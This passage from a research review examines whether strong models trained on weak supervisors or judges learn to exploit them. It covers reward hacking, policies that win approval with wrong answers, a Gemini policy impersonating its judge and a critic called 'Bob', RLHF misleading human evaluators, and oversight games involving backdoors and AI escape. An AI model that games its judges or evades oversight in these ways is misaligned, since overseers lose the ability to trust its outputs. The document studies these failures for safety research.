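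Counting only blind-spot errors, the reinforcement-trained weak model looks far worse on the first dataset and better on the second. Osooli and colleagues infer from this reversal that the weak model's training changes where blind spots arise. But the reversal disappears when the count also includes the strong model's confident errors that the weak model was confident about too. By that total, the strong model made more confident errors under the reinforcement-trained weak model on both datasets. On HH-RLHF, the weak model was also confident about roughly three quarters of them. Those shared errors look more like copying than selective misbehaviour, though without a ceiling model it remains possible that neither model could do better.

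The same breakdown helps interpret the paper's main correlate of blind-spot errors, the variance of the strong model's confidence. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 across the eight results, or 0.89 without the most extreme one. The covariance between the two models' confidence had a weaker correlation with blind-spot errors, at 0.60. But the variance had a correlation of 1.00 with the broader measure, which does not require the weak model to be unsure. So the variance seems to track how often the strong model is confidently wrong more than whether its supervisor could have noticed. On HH-RLHF, blind-spot errors were a smaller share of all errors for the strong model with the larger variance, less than half the share for the other strong model.

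Osooli and colleagues describe this variance as variation over three rounds of relabelling, not across test cases. But squaring the spreads across test cases, which they list separately, gives similar values, though in different rows. If the variance measures how far the model's confidence is from 50%, the correlation is nearly automatic, because these models were right about half the time, and a model with that accuracy and high confidence will make many confident errors.

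Osooli and colleagues present their measure as a way to find risky regions, not as "a definitive proof of strategic intent". None of their results require the student model to represent its supervisor's knowledge.

### Controls that would tell the explanations apart

The easiest missing control would be to train several no-conflict students that differ only in their random seed, to show how many answers flip by chance, and where. If pairs of these students already produced deception scores of 0.2 or 0.3, scores of that size from students with a second goal would be very weak evidence of deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give a reason to take such checks seriously in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found major bugs in the training set-up behind a related claim, and after correcting them for one experiment, they could no longer find evidence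 for that claim.

Stronger models know more of the cases that the supervisor does not. To control for this, researchers could choose test cases so that every strong model knows the same share of them. They would also need to count only answers that the no-conflict student got right. If the score still rose with model strength, it would show that stronger students concentrate their errors more in these cases, which the present comparison cannot show.

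If the penalty produces the selective pattern, raising the conflict strength from 0.5 to 0.8 should move the edge of the trap from 0.75 to 0.90, because the trap ends where the supervisor's confidence is (1 + conflict strength)/2. New errors would then spread into cases that the supervisor knows by Yang and colleagues' definition. A student that was avoiding its supervisor's notice should be less likely to make errors in those cases. Plotting the rate of new errors against the supervisor's confidence, at several strengths, would show whether the errors spread this way. Using a penalty that pushes equally hard whether or not the student is already wrong would remove the trap.

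The best way to test whether noisy labels could explain the pattern is to remove the weak supervisor. Researchers could take correct harmlessness labels and flip nearly half of them at random in a few arbitrarily chosen topics, leaving the other topics clean, much as Burns and colleagues did with their artificial errors. They would then add the helpfulness data. The strong model would have no supervisor's ignorance to exploit, so if new errors gathered in the noisy topics as strongly as they did in the real blind spots, noise would be enough to explain the pattern. If they didn't, the case for something beyond noise would be considerably stronger than it is now.

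Even if these controls ruled out every simple explanation, they would not establish intent. Establishing intent requires evidence that the student's behaviour depends on what it believes about its supervisor. If the contractor who leaves out insulation is merely careless, telling him that a surveyor will inspect the walls should not make him fetch the missing panels from his van. The equivalent test for a model keeps the training and the question fixed and changes only whether the model expects its answer to be checked by a reader who understands the subject or by one who doesn't. A model that reliably gave the harmless answer to the first reader and the harmful answer to the second would be responding to oversight, not just to weak labels.

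Researchers would also want to find a representation inside the model of what the supervisor knows, and to show that altering it changes the model's answers. They would need a student that writes its own replies and can follow an instruction about who is reading. Yang and colleagues' students only scored pairs of replies that others had written.

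## What happens when a strong model is trained to win a weak judge's approval?

In the clearest experiment so far, the strong model got better at its task and then worse, while the weak judge approved more and more of its answers. Unlike training on fixed labels, training for a judge's approval can reward a model for hiding its errors, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a correct one.

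Training also becomes a search for such answers, because the policy keeps producing new answers and repeating those the judge approves. This search can succeed even if the policy has no information about how the judge works.

### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

The share of answers that a judge approves depends on how often the policy is right and on how the judge treats right and wrong answers:

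approval = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Later in training, the policy is right 55% of the time, but the judge accepts 70% of its wrong answers.

- Early: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62
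- Late: 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.495 + 0.315 = 0.81

Approval has risen by 19 percentage points even though the policy has got worse. The share of approved answers that are wrong has tripled from 13% to 39%. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell this apart from real progress, because a policy with 87% accuracy and an unchanged false-positive rate would also have an approval rate of 81%.

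By the same formula, each extra point of accuracy raises approval by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.7 points early in training and 0.2 points later. The policy therefore gains less from correct answers as it exploits the judge more.

To see how the false-positive rate of an unchanged judge can rise over many rounds, take the same starting point and suppose that the judge always catches 32 of the policy's 40 wrong answers and always misses the other 8. Suppose also that each round of training makes every kind of answer as common as it was among the approved answers of the round before. Real training is slower and messier, but the arithmetic shows the direction:

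| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Errors the judge catches | Errors the judge misses | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 62% |
| 1 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 91% |
| 10 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 93% |
| 20 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 95% |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes the errors that the judge catches. It then falls because the judge accepts only 90% of correct answers but all of the errors it can't detect, so these errors become slightly more common relative to correct answers in each round. If the judge accepted only 85% of these errors, correct answers would eventually outnumber them. But on questions the policy can hardly ever solve, even an 85% acceptance rate does harm, because the errors have few correct answers to compete with.

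### Training Gemini against a smaller Gemini

Kenton and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in real training. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They trained the policy on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The policy could reason in private before writing the solution that the judge read. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

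On problems held back from training, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. A second copy of the policy, rewarded for correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, peaked at 77.3%. The judge model solved only 66.7% of these problems itself, so the policy surpassed its supervisor. If we use that 66.7% as the supervisor's score, the policy's PGR at its peak was about 0.56.

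But nobody could have known when to stop without an answer key. In Wang's experiment on school mathematics, the share of answers to new problems that a judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, with no detectable gain in the accuracy of the policy's most likely answers.

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. The coefficient would fall from 0.71 to 0.25 in the worked example above, and it declined steadily in their runs.

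The policy's solutions became strange as well as wrong. They used authoritative language, relied heavily on shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. The policy also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of "Bob", an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions included such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. The prompt probably encouraged this, because it told the policy that it had to convince a judge and that an opponent called Bob would look for errors. This version of the training did not actually include an opponent.

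In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 must come first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. But letter 9 might already be finished or arrive at any point during the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704.

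After reaching 128, the policy added that "Bob can't find flaws", described how easily the judge would follow the argument, and called it an "easy win". The judge had been instructed to ignore persuasive language, but it repeated the reasoning, muddled it by putting letter 9 last instead of first, and approved the answer.

The judge's written evaluations also became more superficial as training went on, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's parameters were frozen, so changes in the policy's solutions must have caused this.

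Another result suggests why exploitation spreads so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded for correct answers improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones. The policy rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward on new problems. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning a generally effective way to convince a judge is easier than learning mathematics that works on new problems. The same trick may work on every question, while a mathematical technique helps with only a few.

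The evidence comes from three training runs on one kind of task, with one run for the comparison based on correct answers. The judge and the policy also come from the same model family, so they may share weaknesses that a human judge would not have.

### Do people accept more wrong answers too?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. On their two tasks, people accepted the models' wrong answers more often after reinforcement learning, although the models were barely more accurate.

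The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes every official test.

Training used automated rewards because having people supply them would have cost too much. On QuALITY, the reward came from a model trained either on people's verdicts about such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot replies. On APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

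Afterwards, 35 people recruited online judged the QuALITY answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward in training | Rise in approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
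|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues give the increases in the first and last rows as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect a change in which questions it failed.

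In the first setting, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. Control models trained on correctness itself became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

However, the training itself had serious problems. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never received the passage. The policy received only the passage's opening, which was not enough to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases.

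A reward model that can't see the passage must accept right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so the policy gains almost nothing from being right and can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing. The policy could rarely have worked out the right answer anyway. When Chandna and colleagues reran this training, the policy learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

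They then repaired the version that used general preferences, gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer policy. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of exploitation. When they removed the full passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but it may not be the only reason the original policy exploited its reward.

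Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of Chandna and colleagues' critique posted on the forum LessWrong. Wen's group said that cutting off long texts is common in such training, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. That is a reasonable model of a very weak supervisor, but it is much more extreme than the standard training Wen's group had claimed to study.

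Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has overturned the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. The programming result looks more reliable than the other two. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. But the programming result comes from only ten evaluators.

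The models in this 2024 study had about 7 billion parameters, and as of October 2026 no later study seems to have repeated its design with human evaluators. The closest in subject is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which measures misleading language rather than how often an evaluator accepts a wrong answer. It found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of a model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled with statements that were literally true.

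### Which of a judge's mistakes does a policy find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Training can reinforce an error only if the policy sometimes makes it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply these two frequencies to predict which mistake a policy will exploit first:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

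One study tested 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone opening brace or just the words "Thought process:". One judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems, even though it was given the correct answer and was about 98% accurate on ordinary solutions. If a policy generates 256 answers per training step and 4% of them are the brace, this judge approves the brace about 6.5 times per step on average. If only 0.3% are the brace, the judge approves it about once every two steps.

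The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, hardly ever wrote such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues mixed them into its earlier fine-tuning data. They varied the proportion of these answers independently of how readily each judge accepted them, then did 36 training runs with seven judges.

At least one worthless pattern took hold in 12 runs, and in each of them the pattern with the highest exposure, measured in approvals per step, took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often did so in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 approvals per step took hold in these runs.

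Exploitation happened only on hard problems, because of how this kind of training compares answers. The policy writes eight answers to a problem, and each approved answer gets a boost that depends on the share *q* of the eight that the judge approved:

boost = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Each approved answer gets a boost of 1.62 if the judge approves two of the eight, but only 0.54 if it approves six. A worthless answer that the judge approves therefore gets about three times as large a boost when most attempts fail.

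Early exploitation thus depends on what the policy already tends to write, but the judge's worst mistakes matter more later. Once the first pattern appears in most answers, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as happened in several runs. When the researchers blocked the first pattern, exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

These results concern the mechanism of exploitation rather than the capability gap, because the judges had the correct answers and some were larger than the policy. The researchers also planted the patterns, so the runs don't show how often exploitation would start without them. Kenton and colleagues' policy needed no planted examples, but its prompt mentioned both Bob and the judge, which may have made comments about them common enough for training to reinforce.

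The direction of a judge's errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and an explanation should cite exactly those that determined the decision. The researchers could compute these features for every request, so they knew the true quality of each explanation throughout training.

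One of the automatic checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite almost every feature, in one case eight when three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Models trained on the true score reached about 0.87.

Random errors could do just as much damage. When a checker had a 30% chance of misreading whether an explanation cited each feature, the true score ended at 0.64. But the checker gave the model only 0.46, and anyone watching that low score would have known something was wrong. A checker that errs towards acceptance gives high scores even as the model gets worse.

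Not every flawed checker caused harm. One that lacked a rule gave wrong scores but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and models trained against it did about as well as those trained on the true score. The same was true of a language model judge, though only in a single run.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the overly lenient checker in ten further runs. In all ten, the true score was lower than in comparable runs with exact scoring, and in seven it was clearly lower. The loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain why. In one comparison, more fine-tuning beforehand raised a model's starting score from 0.67 to 0.76, and the loss rose from 0.02 to 0.09. This suggests that some exploits may need a competent policy, but the evidence comes from one model with two starting points.

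### Selective misbehaviour without intent

Training against a judge removes the wrong answers that the judge catches and keeps those it misses. After enough rounds, most of the policy's remaining errors are ones the judge misses, so the judge finds few errors when it checks the policy's work. The policy needs no information about the judge beyond the rewards, which already reflect what the judge misses.

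In the programming task in Wen and colleagues' study, a program could earn the full reward by handling simple inputs correctly, even if it failed on complicated ones, so training did not reward the model for handling the complicated ones. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test that the human evaluator wrote.

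Some of these errors occur because the policy doesn't know the answer. It had solved Lyu and colleagues' hard problems only once or twice in eight attempts, so it often couldn't produce a correct answer. The fall after the peak in Kenton and colleagues' runs is better evidence of misbehaviour, because the same policy had solved more of the problems earlier in training.

A policy could still keep track of its judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues told the policy in its prompt that the judge might be less capable, and its solutions often discussed the judge. But training reinforces such remarks whenever they raise approval, whether or not they reflect a plan. Even an explicit instruction to mislead the judge had little lasting effect, because the reward overrode it.

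Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but did little better than chance on the model that had only learned from approval. This is what one would expect if the second model had no hidden plan, but it is weak evidence because the detector may have been measuring the wrong signal.

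## Is it the gap or the judge's own weakness that makes exploitation worse?

So far the evidence points more to the judge's own weakness than to the gap between judge and policy. Exploitation varies a lot from judge to judge, and in most language-model experiments a larger policy did no worse under the same judge. But these experiments hardly cover judges that are clearly less skilled than the policy, the case weak supervision is meant to address.

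The answer matters most to someone who can't replace the supervisor. Suppose a company trains a stronger model every year to win the approval of the same panel of reviewers. If exploitation depends on the gap between the model and the panel, the panel becomes less reliable each year, even if its members remain just as careful. If exploitation depends on the panel's own quality, a panel that is good enough this year may stay good enough, and the company should spend its money on better reviewing.

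### Why a weaker judge does not settle it

Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In one experiment, they weakened their judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the same policy exploited it faster. The weakened judge probably could no longer solve the problems itself.

Both explanations predict this result. The judge got worse, and because the policy stayed the same, the gap also got wider.

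The researchers also let a second copy of the policy criticize each solution before the weakened judge decided. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for longer, and longer still when the policy could reply to the criticism. With both criticism and replies, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had been under the ordinary judge with criticism alone. Neither model's size changed between these runs, so the gap in parameters can't explain the differences, but a gap in judging skill still could, because each change affected how well the judge could evaluate solutions.

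To separate the explanations, researchers have to vary the judge and the policy independently, which is called a crossed design. Here is a small one with invented skill scores:

| | Judge with skill 5 | Judge with skill 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with skill 3 | Judge leads by 2 | Judge leads by 4 |
| Policy with skill 5 | Level | Judge leads by 2 |

The judge leads by 2 in two of the four pairings. Exploitation should be the same in those two if only the gap matters, and the same within each column if only the judge's own strength matters.

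### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

Wang ran a larger version of this design on school mathematics problems and reported it in an October 2026 preprint. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. Wang used eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, tested 12 of the 16 possible policy-judge pairings, and did two to four training runs for each pairing.

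He measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. To measure exploitation, he set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then tracked its false-positive rate:

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

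For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later about 86%. The fooled fraction was therefore (0.86 − 0.265)/(1 − 0.265), or 0.81. A value of 1 would mean the judge accepted every wrong answer.

The depth of exploitation is the average fooled fraction over training steps 101 to 150. Its pace is the number of steps before the fraction reaches 0.3 or 0.5 and stays there briefly.

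For the gap, Wang converted the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy to log-odds and subtracted the second from the first. He calls the result the capability gap, but it was positive in all 12 pairings, so it is easiest to think of it as the judge's lead. It runs in the opposite direction from the usual gap in weak-to-strong training, which measures how far the student is ahead of its supervisor. The table gives rank correlations with 95% intervals:

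| | Correlation with the judge's AUC | Correlation with the judge's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Steps until the fooled fraction reaches 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

Policies exploited judges with higher AUC less deeply, and this is the only one of the four correlations whose interval excludes zero. But Wang cannot formally conclude that AUC matters more than the lead, because the difference between their correlations with depth is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00.

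The design makes it hard to tell whether the gap or the judge's own weakness makes exploitation worse. For any one policy, the lead is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Their rankings can differ only when pairings from both policies are compared. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 12 pairings as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

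Wang also chose two comparisons before running most of the experiments. In each, the judge with the larger lead has the lower AUC, so the two explanations predict opposite results.

| Policy and Qwen judge | Judge's lead | AUC | Steps to 0.3 | Steps to 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.816 |
| First pair: 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 89.9 | 0.414 |
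| Second pair: 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.975 |
| Second pair: 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 0.654 |

In both pairs, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner, reaching a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times as fast in the first pair and 1.9 times as fast in the second. If the gap determined how quickly the policy fools a judge, that judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the other.

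AUC can't be the whole explanation either. In the first pair, the judges' AUCs differed by only 0.03, but exploitation was twice as deep under one as under the other. Three judges from different developers each had about 15 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, but the depth was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge. A judge's robustness must also depend on something other than its size and initial AUC.

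### The same judge with a larger policy

For the company with one panel of reviewers, the most useful comparison keeps the judge and enlarges the policy. Four of Wang's judges supervised both policies. Each cell gives the result for the 0.5B policy, then for the 1.5B policy:

| Judge | AUC | Steps to 0.3 | Depth | Change in accuracy by step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740, 0.677 | 14.0, 17.0 | 0.975, 0.965 | −24, −18 points |
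| Qwen 3B | 0.844, 0.808 | 17.4, 22.5 | 0.816, 0.654 | −8, −2 points |
| Qwen 7B | 0.885, 0.873 | 49.4, 44.8 | 0.374, 0.414 | 0, 0 points |
| Llama 3B | 0.762, 0.697 | 18.7, 34.4 | 0.834, 0.802 | −22, −17 points |

Under three of the four judges, the larger policy took longer to reach 0.3, exploited the judge no more deeply and lost less accuracy. Under the 7B judge, it seems to have exploited slightly more, but the difference in depth disappears after correcting for right answers that were automatically marked wrong.

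One result does favour the gap. Under the 7B judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in about 90 steps, while the smaller one took about 192. By the rule Wang had registered in advance, this counted as an effect of policy size under a strong judge. He doesn't accept that conclusion, because exploitation of this judge levelled off just below 0.5 and there was no clear difference at the 0.3 threshold. Rejecting it seems reasonable, since small fluctuations can determine when a run crosses a threshold so close to its plateau, but it does mean he overruled his own test.

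The AUC column shows that all four judges were worse at telling right from wrong in the larger policy's answers, even before reinforcement learning began, presumably because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. A judge's quality therefore depends partly on the policy it is judging, and it can fall as policies improve even if the judge doesn't change. A wider gap could worsen exploitation by making the judge weaker, in which case the gap and the judge's weakness would not be rival explanations. In these runs the lower AUC did not lead to deeper exploitation, but the larger policy was only three times the size of the smaller one.

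Only one judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The 1.5B policy exploited this judge about as quickly as it exploited the Qwen 1.5B judge (18 steps to reach 0.3, against 17) and to almost the same degree (0.980 against 0.965). Both values are so close to 1 that the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse.

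As a control, Wang also trained both policies on the correct answers. The larger one gained 5.4 points on new problems (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its failure to improve when it was trained with them. The smaller one showed no detectable gain even with correct answers. It may have been too weak to learn much in 150 steps, which makes it a poor stand-in for a typical policy.

The experiments cover one task, one way of prompting the judge, and small models. Wang is the only author. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. He says he checked all the numbers, and the paper lists what was specified in advance and every departure from it.

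### Larger policies against a weak marker

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested much larger policies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the weighted points a good answer should satisfy. A judge decided which points an answer satisfied, and the reward was those points' share of the total weight. A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers, but only for measurement.

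Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical points, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all points and the strong judge about 5%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of a judge's newly credited points that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. At the start, the weak judge wrongly credited medical points at twice the strong judge's rate, and this difference grew to three to four times among newly credited points.

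The researchers then repeated the medical training under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, up from the 7 billion used so far. For all three sizes, the share of wrongly credited new points began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. All three earned similar rewards from the weak judge, but the larger policies scored higher with the panel, so less of their reward was undeserved.

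This is better evidence than Wang's that a larger policy need not exploit a weak judge more, because the policies are more capable and the range of sizes is wider. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once. It is also unclear whether any policy was better at the task than GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison may not include an outmatched judge.

A better judge did not completely solve the problem. After the policy's medical training under the strong judge, the panel models preferred its answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy learned to write longer answers that covered more but contained more errors. Even if the judge's quality is what matters, that quality has to include using a rubric that rewards the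 right things.

### Reward models that are far smaller than the policy

An older experiment comes closest to testing a really wide gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of people. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences, and a policy then trained against one of the smaller models. The true score, given by the large reward model, first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed this formula:

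true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the policy from where it started (the square root of the KL divergence). α describes how useful the reward is at first, and β describes how quickly exploitation cancels the benefit. The true score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β × d.

In these experiments α was about the same for every reward model, and β was smaller for larger ones. Suppose α is 2. If β is 1, the true score peaks at 2.7, when *d* is also 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.8, the peak rises to 3.6 and comes later, at a *d* of 4.5. With a better judge, the policy can therefore train further before its true score starts to fall, and it reaches a higher score.

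Gao and colleagues then kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times its size. The true score peaked at almost the same *d* for both policies, and the difference between the reward model's score and the true score was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less from the training, mainly because it started out better. A reward model of 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

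So at a very wide gap in parameters, a policy five times larger did not exploit its reward model more. But the experiment tested only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend. A reward model trained for one narrow job on 90,000 comparisons may also have different weaknesses from a chatbot prompted to judge.

Newer work fits the view that the judge sets the limit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model. It found that performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and *K* is how far training may move the policy. The formula does not include policy size. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further training gains nothing. This limit is hard to raise because it grows with the logarithm of *M*. Starting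 from 10,000 comparisons, doubling log *M* requires 100 million.

Wang also cites an unpublished 2025 study by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov that varied both models' sizes on creative writing and found that the reward model's size mattered most. Small policies can have weaknesses too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training on preferences without a separate reward model and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

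### When a stronger policy does do more harm

Other experiments show that capability can make exploitation worse even when the reward formula stays the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulators with nine deliberately flawed reward formulas. They increased the agents' size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents had worse true performance, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

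In one case, an agent controlled a car that had to join a motorway. The real aim was to shorten everyone's journey, but the formula rewarded average speed. Smaller agents let the car join, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road permanently, so the many cars already on the motorway drove faster and the average rose, but the stopped car never arrived.

The formula was equally flawed for every agent, so its quality can't explain why only the larger ones did this. Tests on small agents alone would not have revealed the problem. But larger agents don't always do worse. In a video game where the formula rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents earned more reward and also scored more points.

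These agents were small networks in simulators, rewarded by formulas rather than by a judge reading an argument, but the same thing could happen with language models. A policy can only exploit a mistake that it sometimes produces, and a more capable policy may produce convincing wrong answers that a weaker one never would. Wang acknowledges that testing two policy sizes can't rule out such a capability threshold. On fixed labels, stronger students also had higher deception scores, though the way the score is calculated may account for much of the increase.

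### What the Elo model implies

Engels and colleagues' model leaves open whether oversight depends on the gap, though they are often cited for the idea that it does. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

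Each model has a general Elo, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate game Elos as overseer and as opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's game Elo − overseer's game Elo) / 400))

Between its two plateaus, a game Elo rises in a straight line with general Elo. Suppose that each extra point of general Elo adds *m* points to the overseer's game Elo and *n* points to the opponent's. The overseer's advantage is then a constant plus m × (overseer's general Elo) − n × (opponent's general Elo). This gives three special cases:

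- If *m* equals *n*, only the gap in general Elo matters.
- If *n* is zero, perhaps because opponents have reached the upper plateau, only the overseer's ability matters. The opponent can get stronger indefinitely without winning more often.
- If *m* is zero, only the opponent's ability matters.

None of the four games clearly showed the first case. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, but stronger opponents hardly improved. In Debate this is partly by design, because the two debaters argue against each other. In Mafia, both sides improved, but overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved steeply and overseers barely improved. But stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and a working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to escape notice.

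Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a gap of 400 in general Elo, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates generally fall as the gap widens. They are calculated from fitted lines, not observed, and they assume the best possible chain of oversight, in which a trusted model can oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Debate looks much safer than the other games mostly because a judge that guesses is right half the time.

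The low figures are a reason to worry about wide gaps, but they do not show that the gap itself is the cause. The games also involved no training. The opponents misbehaved because a prompt told them to, so they had no chance to find an overseer's weaknesses by trial and error over hundreds of training steps.

### The combination nobody has tested

The experiments differ in what they varied and in how far the policy outgrew its judge:

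| Work | Judges or rewards | Policies | Policy's size relative to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | One model, ordinary or weakened | One | Larger |
| Wang | Eight models | Two sizes | 0.06 to 2.6 times |
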